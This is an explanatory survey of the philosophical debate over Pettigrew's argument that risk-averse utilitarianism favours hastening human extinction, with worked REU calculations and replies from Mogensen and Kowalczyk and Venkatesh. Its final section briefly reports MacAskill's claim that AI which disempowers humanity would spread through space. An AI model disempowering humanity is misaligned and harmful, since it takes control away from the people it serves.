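On the Effective Altruism Forum, alejandro objected that a utilitarian has no reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. He imagined Sheila, the birdwatcher, with a chance to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Her friend Zero explains by phone why his moral views forbid this, but she remains unconvinced and diverts the trolley, as her own values require. A risk-neutral utilitarian leading the climb is in a similar position, alejandro argued. The others' attitudes to risk have no weight in themselves, though she has a reason to turn back if facing the danger would annoy them enough, because annoyance lowers welfare.

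Pettigrew answered that the two cases differ. Which moral view is correct may be a matter of fact, so Sheila can think Zero is wrong. Attitudes to risk are more like preferences, and no one's is the correct one. He conceded that a total hedonist utilitarian can consistently deny any duty to consider others' attitudes to risk. He thought this view was incorrect but was unsure how to settle the question.

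His answer explains why the leader can't dismiss the cautious climbers as mistaken, but not why she should give up her own attitude, which isn't mistaken either, for theirs. This gap is serious because the second argument is supposed to persuade risk-neutral utilitarians in particular.

### Overriding what everyone prefers

Pettigrew raised another difficulty himself, after the philosopher Teru Thomas pressed him on it. According to the ex ante Pareto principle, it is wrong to choose an option when everyone affected prefers another, judged before the outcome is known. His method can violate this principle. In his example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob is slightly risk-averse, with k = 1.4. Someone must choose between two options for them, and a fair coin decides what each of them gets:

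| | Ann (heads / tails) | Bob (heads / tails) | Total (heads / tails) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 12 / −8 | 0 / 0 | 12 / −8 |
| Option B | 1 / 1 | 12 / −8 | 13 / −7 |

(Pettigrew's prose gives the payoff on tails as 8, but his table has −8, and the example works only with the minus sign.) Ann prefers A, which has an expected utility of 2 for her, against 1 for B. Bob also prefers A. It gives him 0 for certain, while B has an REU of about −0.42 for him, because he gives a weight of about 0.62 to losing 8 and 0.38 to gaining 12. But B has the higher total welfare however the coin lands, so anyone who applies REU to total welfare must choose B, which neither of them wants.

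Pettigrew replies that this problem is not unique to REU. If the total measures how good an outcome is, B is certain to turn out better than A, so every plausible decision theory will favour B, including the longtermists' own. He attributes the conflict to Ann and Bob's different attitudes to risk, and he thinks it would be wrong to call an attitude irrational merely because it leads to such conflicts.

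The example is built from a gamble that Ann would take and Bob would refuse. Option A gives Ann the gamble and Bob the safe payoff. Option B swaps them and adds a small bonus, which raises the total. In a note, Pettigrew credits Simon Blessenohl, who published on the problem in 2020, with showing that any such disagreement is enough to construct an example like this. Ann and Bob could have the same attitude to risk and disagree only about the probability of an event.

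The philosopher Jacob Nebel pointed out on the Forum that the conflict can arise even when everyone has the same aversion to risk, as he had shown in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020). Pettigrew added the correction to his post. Suppose two people can each have 3 units of welfare for certain, or toss a coin that gives 8 to one of them and 0 to the other. If both have the risk function R(x) = x², the toss is worth only 2 to each of them, so both prefer the certain 3. But the toss always produces a total of 8, against 6 for the certain option. Each person faces a risk while the total does not vary, so a rule based only on the total counts no risk against the toss.

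Pettigrew's defence survives Nebel's correction, since every plausible rule for maximising total welfare would still choose the toss. But the problem now comes from allowing that individuals may reasonably care about risk, as Pettigrew's second premise does. If everyone instead maximised expected utility with the same probabilities, the sum of their expected utilities would equal the expected total, and no conflict could arise.

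A Forum commenter whom Pettigrew calls Richard proposed avoiding the conflict by adjusting the values, so that harms to Bob count for more and benefits to him for less. Pettigrew thought it strange to build this into an account of goodness. He asked why a benefit to Bob should add less good to the world just because Bob dislikes risk.

### Mogensen's dilemma

In December 2022 Mogensen used cases of this kind to raise a different objection, that nobody can justify overriding unanimous preferences by appealing to respect for people's attitudes to risk. He did not argue that overriding them is always wrong, which would assume that utilitarianism is false.

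A choice made for a group can take such attitudes into account in two ways. Pettigrew combines everyone's risk functions into one and applies it to total welfare. The alternative is to calculate each person's REU and add up the results. Mogensen compares the two methods with a coin flip. Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the risk function R(x) = x², can either have a welfare of 5 each for certain or take a flip that gives 11 to one of them and 0 to the other. For each of them, the flip has an REU of (1/2)² × 11 = 2.75.

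| | REU of total welfare | Sum of each person's REU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 each for certain | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Coin flip | 11 | 2.75 + 2.75 = 5.5 |

On Pettigrew's method we should choose the flip, and on the alternative we should choose the certain option. Mogensen thinks the reasons behind the Risk Principle clearly support the alternative. Buchak defends her principle by saying that we should impose only risks that nobody could reasonably reject, and here both people would reject the flip. Her defence resembles T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory on which we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect.

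A utilitarian cannot adopt the alternative method, however, because it recommends an option that is certain to produce less welfare. Other consequentialists might avoid this case. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, could say that 5 each is a better outcome than 11 and 0. So Mogensen adapts a second case from Nebel, using the four Allais gambles. Afryea and Beom-seok both have the usual preferences, for B over A and for C over D. The first option gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C. The second gives her A and him D. Both prefer the first option. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two options give out the same pair of prizes, differing at most in who gets which, so their outcomes are equally good on any impartial view. Someone who thinks we must choose the first option therefore cares about something besides how good the outcomes are.

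The alternative method also has trouble with choices that affect who will exist. To calculate a person's REU, one needs her welfare in every possible outcome, and she has no level of welfare in outcomes where she never exists. Mogensen considers three ways around this:

- Count only people who are certain to exist. He finds this acceptable, but it makes respect for people's attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the far future.
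- Treat never existing as a welfare of zero. He finds it incredible that non-existent people have a level of welfare, any more than logic has a temperature.
- Take each possible population in turn, calculate each member's REU on the assumption that this population exists, and add up the results. Then apply REU again to the uncertainty about which population there will be.

The third proposal is the most promising, and he rejects it with an example that he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. There are three equally likely states of the world, and everyone again has R(x) = x². A dash means that the person never exists:

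| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afryea, in both gambles | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok, in both gambles | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, in gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, in gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in that Csaba exists in state 3, with a life worth living. Under G, each state has a different population, so once you know the population you know everyone's welfare. G's welfare totals are 4, 10 and 10, and its value is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.67.

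Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population. Given that this population exists, the two states are equally likely, so Afryea's REU is 10/4, Beom-seok's is 10/4 and Csaba's is 1/4, which add up to 5.25. The value of H is therefore 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or about 4.56 (Mogensen's working paper gives 4.55). So the proposal ranks H well below G, although H only adds a good life.

Csaba's existence merges two previously separate states, and the proposal then applies caution twice, once within the merged population and once across populations. Grouping outcomes this way would not change the answer under expected utility theory, but it can under REU. Pettigrew's method avoids this problem. Applied to the totals of 4, 10 and 11, it values H at about 6.78, which is correctly above G.

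Pettigrew's method therefore works for choices about extinction, but respect for persons doesn't support it. The method that respect for persons does support is unavailable to consequentialists and fails when we don't know who will exist. Mogensen concludes that if respect for others' attitudes to risk favours extinction at all, it may do so only for people who reject consequentialism. His claim about future people also counts against the advice on climate policy in Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change*. He says he knows of no method that succeeds, but his example rules out only one candidate and doesn't prove that every method must fail in this way.

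### Pettigrew's reply and the published paper

Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, a blog post from June of that year, answered that we must primarily justify to other people the attitude to risk we use, rather than the choice that results from it. He begins with a disagreement about probabilities. Asa and Bea will be affected by a choice between 2 units of total welfare for certain and a gamble that yields 5 if the FTSE 100 share index rises and nothing otherwise. Asa thinks a rise is 50% likely, while Bea puts it at 25%. They have the same evidence, and both views are rational. Maximising expected welfare means choosing the gamble on Asa's probabilities (2.5 against 2) and the certain option on Bea's (1.25 against 2). Utilitarianism fixes the value of the outcomes but not whose probabilities to use. We could therefore use probabilities justifiable to both of them without valuing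 anything besides welfare. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of attitudes to risk.

Pettigrew accepts that his method will sometimes override a unanimous preference. If the people affected complained, he would reply that they were solving a different problem, because each considered only her own welfare while he considered everyone's. He would add that he had justified to them the attitude to risk he used.

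Mogensen answers this reply in the version of his paper published in *Noûs* in 2024, which drops the coin flip but keeps the Allais case and gambles G and H. He grants that consequentialism may leave the attitude to risk open. But he argues that if the only moral reasons come from the effective pursuit of good outcomes, and several attitudes suit that pursuit equally well, then nothing requires us to use the attitudes of the people affected. Any such requirement must come from an independent ideal of respect.

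He argues that this ideal would also forbid us to override what both people want in the Allais case. Suppose you are trying to promote the welfare of Afryea and Beom-seok, and you choose the option that neither prefers. You could tell them that no option has a higher REU of total welfare on their shared risk function. But the two options tie on any risk function, so your answer shows no regard for their attitudes in particular. The published version also compares such a choice with paternalism, since you would be acting for their sake while substituting your judgement for theirs. The choice is in one way harder to defend than ordinary paternalism, because you don't claim to know better.

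Pettigrew could avoid the problem in the Allais case by letting unanimous preferences break ties. This would not help with the coin flip, where his method requires the option that neither person wants. It also would not answer Mogensen's first and more damaging point, that if consequentialism permits any reasonable attitude to risk, a risk-neutral longtermist may stay risk-neutral and keep giving to the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew's first argument doesn't use the Risk Principle, so a longtermist who is herself risk-averse still has to answer it.

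## 2024 to 2026: the published paper and the replies to it

Pettigrew's paper appeared in *The Monist*, a philosophy journal, in April 2024. He kept the four futures and their numbers from the August 2022 version, but replaced both stories that support the argument and cut most of the material on choosing for other people.

In the published paper, Sheila changes from a birdwatcher to a total hedonist utilitarian with money to give away. Her adviser offers her a choice between 49 extra happy lives for certain and an equal chance of 100 or none, all after her death. Pettigrew thinks she can rationally take the 49. The arithmetic is the same as for the birds, but Sheila will not be alive to regret a lost gamble, so this version avoids the objection about regret from the Effective Altruism Forum. It also requires the reader to grant more. Most people would let a birdwatcher be cautious with her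 own holiday, but a risk-neutral longtermist disputes that a donor may be cautious when every life counts equally.

Pettigrew replaces the climbers with a party held during the COVID-19 pandemic. The organiser can spend her budget on air filters, which would make the evening safe but only moderately good, or on better catering, which would make it very good if nobody is infectious and bad if somebody is. Everyone agrees on the values and the probabilities. The organiser is risk-neutral and would choose the catering, but most of her guests are cautious enough to prefer the filters. Pettigrew thinks she should buy the filters, and again concludes that cautious people's attitudes deserve extra weight. The climbing example supported that conclusion better, because only three of the eight climbers wanted to turn back. Most of the party guests are cautious, so giving everyone's attitudes equal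 weight could also favour the filters.

In the published paper, Pettigrew drops the three-part revised Risk Principle, the clause about not knowing which population will exist, and the section on overriding unanimous preferences. He now says only that we should combine the attitudes of the people affected in some way that favours the more risk-averse. He doesn't explain how to extend this from party guests, who all exist, to people who may never exist.

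### The argument about imprecise probabilities

Pettigrew added a reply to readers who think nobody can assign precise probabilities to the far future. They might represent their uncertainty with a set of probability functions. Theories of how to choose with such a set differ, but they agree that a chooser should prefer one option to another if it ranks higher on every function in the set. Pettigrew says that the Quiet End Foundation ranks above the Happy Future Fund across a wide range of probabilities, and therefore does so for a set drawn from that range.

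The inference is valid, but the range is narrower than his graphs suggest, because they mostly vary probabilities that hardly affect the ranking. At k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation loses if the chance of misery is below 40% of Pettigrew's figure, or if the chance of the happy future is more than about twice his figure. At k = 2, it can win even if the happy future is as likely as one in 3,300, but misery still needs a probability of about 10^-8. Anyone unsure enough to want a set of probability functions would surely include some outside these limits.

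When the probability functions in a set disagree about which option is best, the answer depends on the decision rule. Suppose the chance of misery ranges across the set from one in a billion to Pettigrew's one in 10 million, with his other figures nearly unchanged. A donor who judges each option by the function on which it does worst would still choose the Quiet End Foundation, but a donor who acts only when all the functions agree would have no reason to choose it.

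Pettigrew ends by saying that the conclusions of both arguments must be wrong, but he writes, "I can't pinpoint where the argument itself goes astray". He tentatively suggests that he may have refuted the consequentialism behind longtermism. He does not want readers to redirect their donations.

### Consent instead of deference

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh replied in the same issue with *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024). They begin by asking why anyone should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If a person's attitude is only her own judgement about how to pursue her goals, someone acting in her interests has little reason to follow it, unless he is her legal proxy or elected representative. If the attitude is part of her interests, there is a conflict like the one Mogensen (2024) found with the Allais gambles, where everyone affected prefers one of two equally good options. Kowalczyk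 and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't express people's interests.

They also see no principled reason to give cautious people extra weight, since this treats the complaint "you took too much risk" as more serious than "you took too little". One could instead average all reasonable attitudes to risk, or rank one option above another only when it is better on every reasonable attitude. The second method would not rank Pettigrew's two charities, because risk-neutral and risk-averse people disagree about which is better.

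Buchak concedes that the asymmetry rests on intuitions about cases, so Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer another explanation of those intuitions. They return to the example of the climbers, which Pettigrew had by then dropped, and suggest that the leader should turn back because she should avoid a significant risk of harm to which the others have not consented. To distinguish this explanation from Pettigrew's, they imagine a patient who agrees to a risky operation that is beneficial on average. A surgeon may operate without knowing the patient's attitude to risk, but Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid it because the patient might be very cautious. Their explanation also covers why you may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since nobody can be harmed. Pettigrew needed a special restriction to reach that verdict.

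The explanation works for the party too. If the organiser told her guests in advance that there would be no filters, and they came anyway, spending the money on food would seem much less objectionable, although their attitudes to risk would be the same. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh need only show that a duty to avoid unconsented harm fits the intuitions better, which it does. They don't claim that the duty exists. This leaves Pettigrew's second argument without its main support, but his first argument, which uses the donor's own attitude to risk, doesn't rely on these cases.

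### When a choice changes people's attitudes

Deference has a further problem when a choice determines who will exist. In the case "Earlier or Later?", you can have a child in your turbulent twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. You can instead have a different child in your stable thirties who is certain to be satisfied and will grow up to like risk. In "City or Suburb?", the child faces the same gamble wherever you live. The suburb makes a child cautious and the city makes a child risk-seeking, but life in the suburb is slightly better.

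Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Let the cautious attitude be R(x) = x² and the risk-seeking one R(x) = √x:

| Option | Child's attitude | Welfare (equal chances) | REU on cautious attitude | REU on risk-seeking attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | Cautious | 10 or −10 | −5 | 4.1 |
| Later | Risk-seeking | 2 for certain | 2 | 2 |
| Suburb | Cautious | 11 or −9 | −4 | 5.1 |
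| City | Risk-seeking | 10 or −10 | −5 | 4.1 |

You will have done wrong whether you have the child earlier or wait, because the only person affected will have an attitude to risk that favours the other choice. If you have the child earlier, she will be cautious, and judged by her attitude to risk, you should have waited. If you wait, the child will like risk, and judged by his attitude, you should not have waited. It is also strange that having a child who is certain to be satisfied could be wrong merely because he will like risk.

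The philosopher Krister Bykvist proposed that, in similar puzzles about changing preferences, we judge each life by the desires we would have in it. Here, that rule gives −5 for the earlier child and 2 for the later one, so it favors waiting. In the other case, it gives −4 for the suburb and 4.1 for the city, so it favors the city. But the city child has the same chances as the suburban child and is worse off in both outcomes, and the suburb is better by exactly 1 on any single attitude to risk. The rule favors the city only because it uses a different attitude to risk for each option, which REU forbids.

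In 2022, Pettigrew gave a partial answer, that we should refuse a gamble if every possible population would refuse it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that all possible populations would be risk-averse, and say the puzzles return if populations are risk-averse to different degrees. But if every population had a k above the threshold of about 1.41, each would rank the Quiet End Foundation first, so the choice between charities would have no counterpart to "Earlier or Later?"

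The problem in "City or Suburb?" could still arise. Suppose a donor judges each option using the average k of the possible populations, weighted by their probabilities under that option. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation makes the extinction population slightly more likely, which shifts the average. Near k = 1.5, if the extinction population's k were about 0.2 higher than the mediocre future's, this shift would cancel the foundation's whole advantage over doing nothing. Pettigrew could avoid this by using one attitude to risk for all the options, but he would then have to say whose attitude to use.

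### Reducing misery directly

The other objections apply to both of Pettigrew's arguments. Even if the donor is right to be risk-averse and wants above all to avoid the miserable future, she could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, instead of working for extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, for any given cut in the chance of misery, it is better to move the probability to the mediocre or happy future than to extinction. This holds whatever one's attitude to risk, because both of those futures are better than extinction.

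In Pettigrew's model at k = 1.5, the lost chances of better futures cancel about 40% of what the Quiet End Foundation gains by averting misery. Direct work wouldn't lose those chances, so it would do more good even if it removed only 60% as much misery. At k = 2, it would need to remove 90% as much. The comparison depends on how hard direct work is, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that threats of this kind may return over a long future. They think direct work is more feasible, and it might also benefit people alive now.

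They also doubt that the Quiet End Foundation could end humanity quietly. Most people would not accept voluntary extinction, so realistic attempts would probably involve violence or other harm, and a failed attempt could leave the survivors in a worse world. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, likewise considers extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because measures against one may make the other more likely. A very small side effect would reverse Pettigrew's result. At k = 1.5, the foundation would lose its advantage over doing nothing if it added one chance of misery for every 17 million chances of extinction.

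These objections defeat the practical advice more clearly than they defeat the ranking behind it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were the options, but they deny that those are the options. Someone who finds it absurd to prefer painless extinction over humanity's present prospects still has to explain what is wrong with the model.

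### Doom on two planets

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's last case, "Doom Twice or Once?", is a problem for REU itself. There are two planets, ours and one nearby. With probability 0.3, civilisation becomes a dystopia wherever it survives, and with probability 0.7 it becomes a utopia. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. If R(x) = x², the gamble on one planet is worth −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, so extinction is better according to REU.

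Humanity can end itself now, or first wait to see whether technology will let it reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there. The chance of this is one half. If humanity goes now, the other planet's gamble remains, worth −2. If it waits, there is a 15% chance of a dystopia on the other planet, a 50% chance that both planets end up extinct, and a 35% chance of a utopia there. The REU of waiting is

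(1 − 0.85²) × (−100) + (0.85² − 0.35²) × 0 + 0.35² × 100 = −27.75 + 12.25 = −15.5.

So humanity should go now, although waiting might have prevented a gamble that is bad according to the theory. Waiting halves the chances of both utopia and dystopia on the other planet. This cuts the weight on utopia to a quarter, from 0.49 to 0.1225, but the weight on dystopia only to a little more than half, from 0.51 to 0.2775. Under expected utility theory, replacing half of a bad gamble with something better could never make it worse.

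Decision theorists already knew that REU can recommend refusing free information. Buchak defends such refusals by arguing that information may mislead, but a new ability to act carries no such danger, so her defence doesn't help here. The case removes one reason a risk-averse donor might have had for delaying extinction, which helps Pettigrew's conclusion but makes his decision theory look worse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether the case is a strong enough reason to give up REU.

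### Many gambles or one

A more general challenge to REU is that people make many risky choices in a lifetime. Thoma (2019) argued in *Risk aversion and the long run* that if people evaluate whole courses of action, REU recommends approximately what expected utility does. Wilkinson examines this argument in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* with a choice between a donation that cures one person of blindness for certain and one that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. With R(x) = x², the risky donation is worth 0.0101 and the safe one is worth 1. But over a long enough series of independent choices, the average result of the risky donation is almost certain to be close to its expected value of 1.01, so REU favours taking the risk each time.

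With these numbers the reversal takes about 320,000 choices. (Wilkinson's text gives 11, but after 11 risky donations there is still a 90% chance that nobody has been cured.) Wilkinson also proves, for continuous risk functions, that if one option has a higher expected value than another, REU will rank it higher once enough other risky decisions follow, even decisions of different kinds. The number needed depends on the stakes, and however many decisions follow, some choice has stakes high enough for REU and expected value to rank the options differently. Wilkinson therefore concludes that risk aversion still matters, especially for rare and momentous decisions such as whether to start a war.

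However many donors give to the Happy Future Fund, their donations are not independent gambles that could average out, because they all shift the probabilities of the same four futures for humanity. Outcomes could in principle average out across independent civilisations elsewhere. But if each had a one in 100,000 chance of a happy future, there would have to be hundreds of thousands of them before even one happy future was nearly certain. Long-run arguments therefore give a longtermist little help against Pettigrew's calculation.

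In the new Sheila case, Pettigrew writes N for the welfare that the universe will contain whatever Sheila does, and treats it as fixed. A real donor would be very uncertain about N. Wilkinson notes that enough background uncertainty pushes any plausible theory towards the option with the higher expected value. Suppose N could fall anywhere in a range of W happy lives, with every value equally likely and independent of her choice. With R(x) = x², the gamble then adds about 50 − 2,500/W to the REU of the universe, while the safe option adds 49, so Sheila should gamble if the range is wider than about 2,500 lives. REU therefore supports her caution only if she knows almost exactly how well everyone else will fare.

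### Caution about making a difference

Another possible reason the safe option appeals to people is that they want Sheila's money to achieve something, which need not be a concern about how well the universe goes. Pettigrew defends the option partly by saying that it is sure to create some goodness, while the gamble may create none. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises on charitable giving, published the report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* It distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst states of the world from wanting to avoid having no effect or doing harm. The report also models aversion to acting on very uncertain probabilities.

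Rethink Priorities uses REU to model avoiding the worst. Its bad states combine great suffering among farmed hens or shrimp with an existential catastrophe that destroys the future's value. Because none of these states involves a long miserable future for humanity, catastrophe is something to prevent, as in Buchak's model. Projects to reduce existential risk come out between five and a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best option if their benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years, but only about as cost-effective as campaigns against cages for hens if the benefits last 100 to 1,000 years.

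Aversion to making no difference has the opposite effect. Rethink Priorities finds that a donor should not fund any of the existential-risk projects it considered if she would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain. If her risk function is x^k, her k is about 1.3, which is below the 1.41 at which Pettigrew's donor starts to prefer extinction.

The result for such a donor can be calculated from Pettigrew's numbers, with k = 1.5 and REU applied to the change a donation makes instead of to the total value of the future. The calculation assumes that if the Happy Future Fund prevents extinction, one of the other futures happens instead, with chances in proportion to their probabilities, and that any extinction the Quiet End Foundation causes replaces those futures in the same proportions. Giving to the Happy Future Fund is then worth about −15 million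 utiles, because it might bring about the miserable future, while giving to the Quiet End Foundation is worth about −1.5 billion, because it might prevent the happy one. The donor should give to neither, and the Quiet End Foundation is by far the worse choice. If people want Sheila to take the safe 49 lives because they want her money to do some good, her example supports a kind of caution that counts against hastening extinction.

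### From extinction to concentrated power

Some longtermists have since moved towards the direct work that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recommend. In March 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) invited users of the Effective Altruism Forum to discuss reducing extinction risk and increasing the future's value as rival priorities. By May 2026, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) was describing a shift towards risks such as extreme concentration of power. Pettigrew's miserable future, in which an oligarchy enslaves nearly everyone, is a risk of this kind. But Hutchinson attributes the shift to better prospects for aligning AI with human goals, the pace of AI progress and the state of American government, and does not list attitudes to risk among the reasons.

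One reply to Hutchinson, from MacAskill, does bear on the model. He wrote that AI would go on to spread through space in essentially all cases where it disempowers humanity, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve. He puts the chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at below 1%. His point makes no difference to the model if only human pleasure and pain count. But Pettigrew also claimed that counting artificial minds would strengthen the case for the Quiet End Foundation, assuming few of them would exist in the extinction future. If MacAskill is right, vast numbers of other minds, happy or miserable, could exist after human extinction, and a donor who counts them could not assume that ending humanity would rule out the worst outcome.
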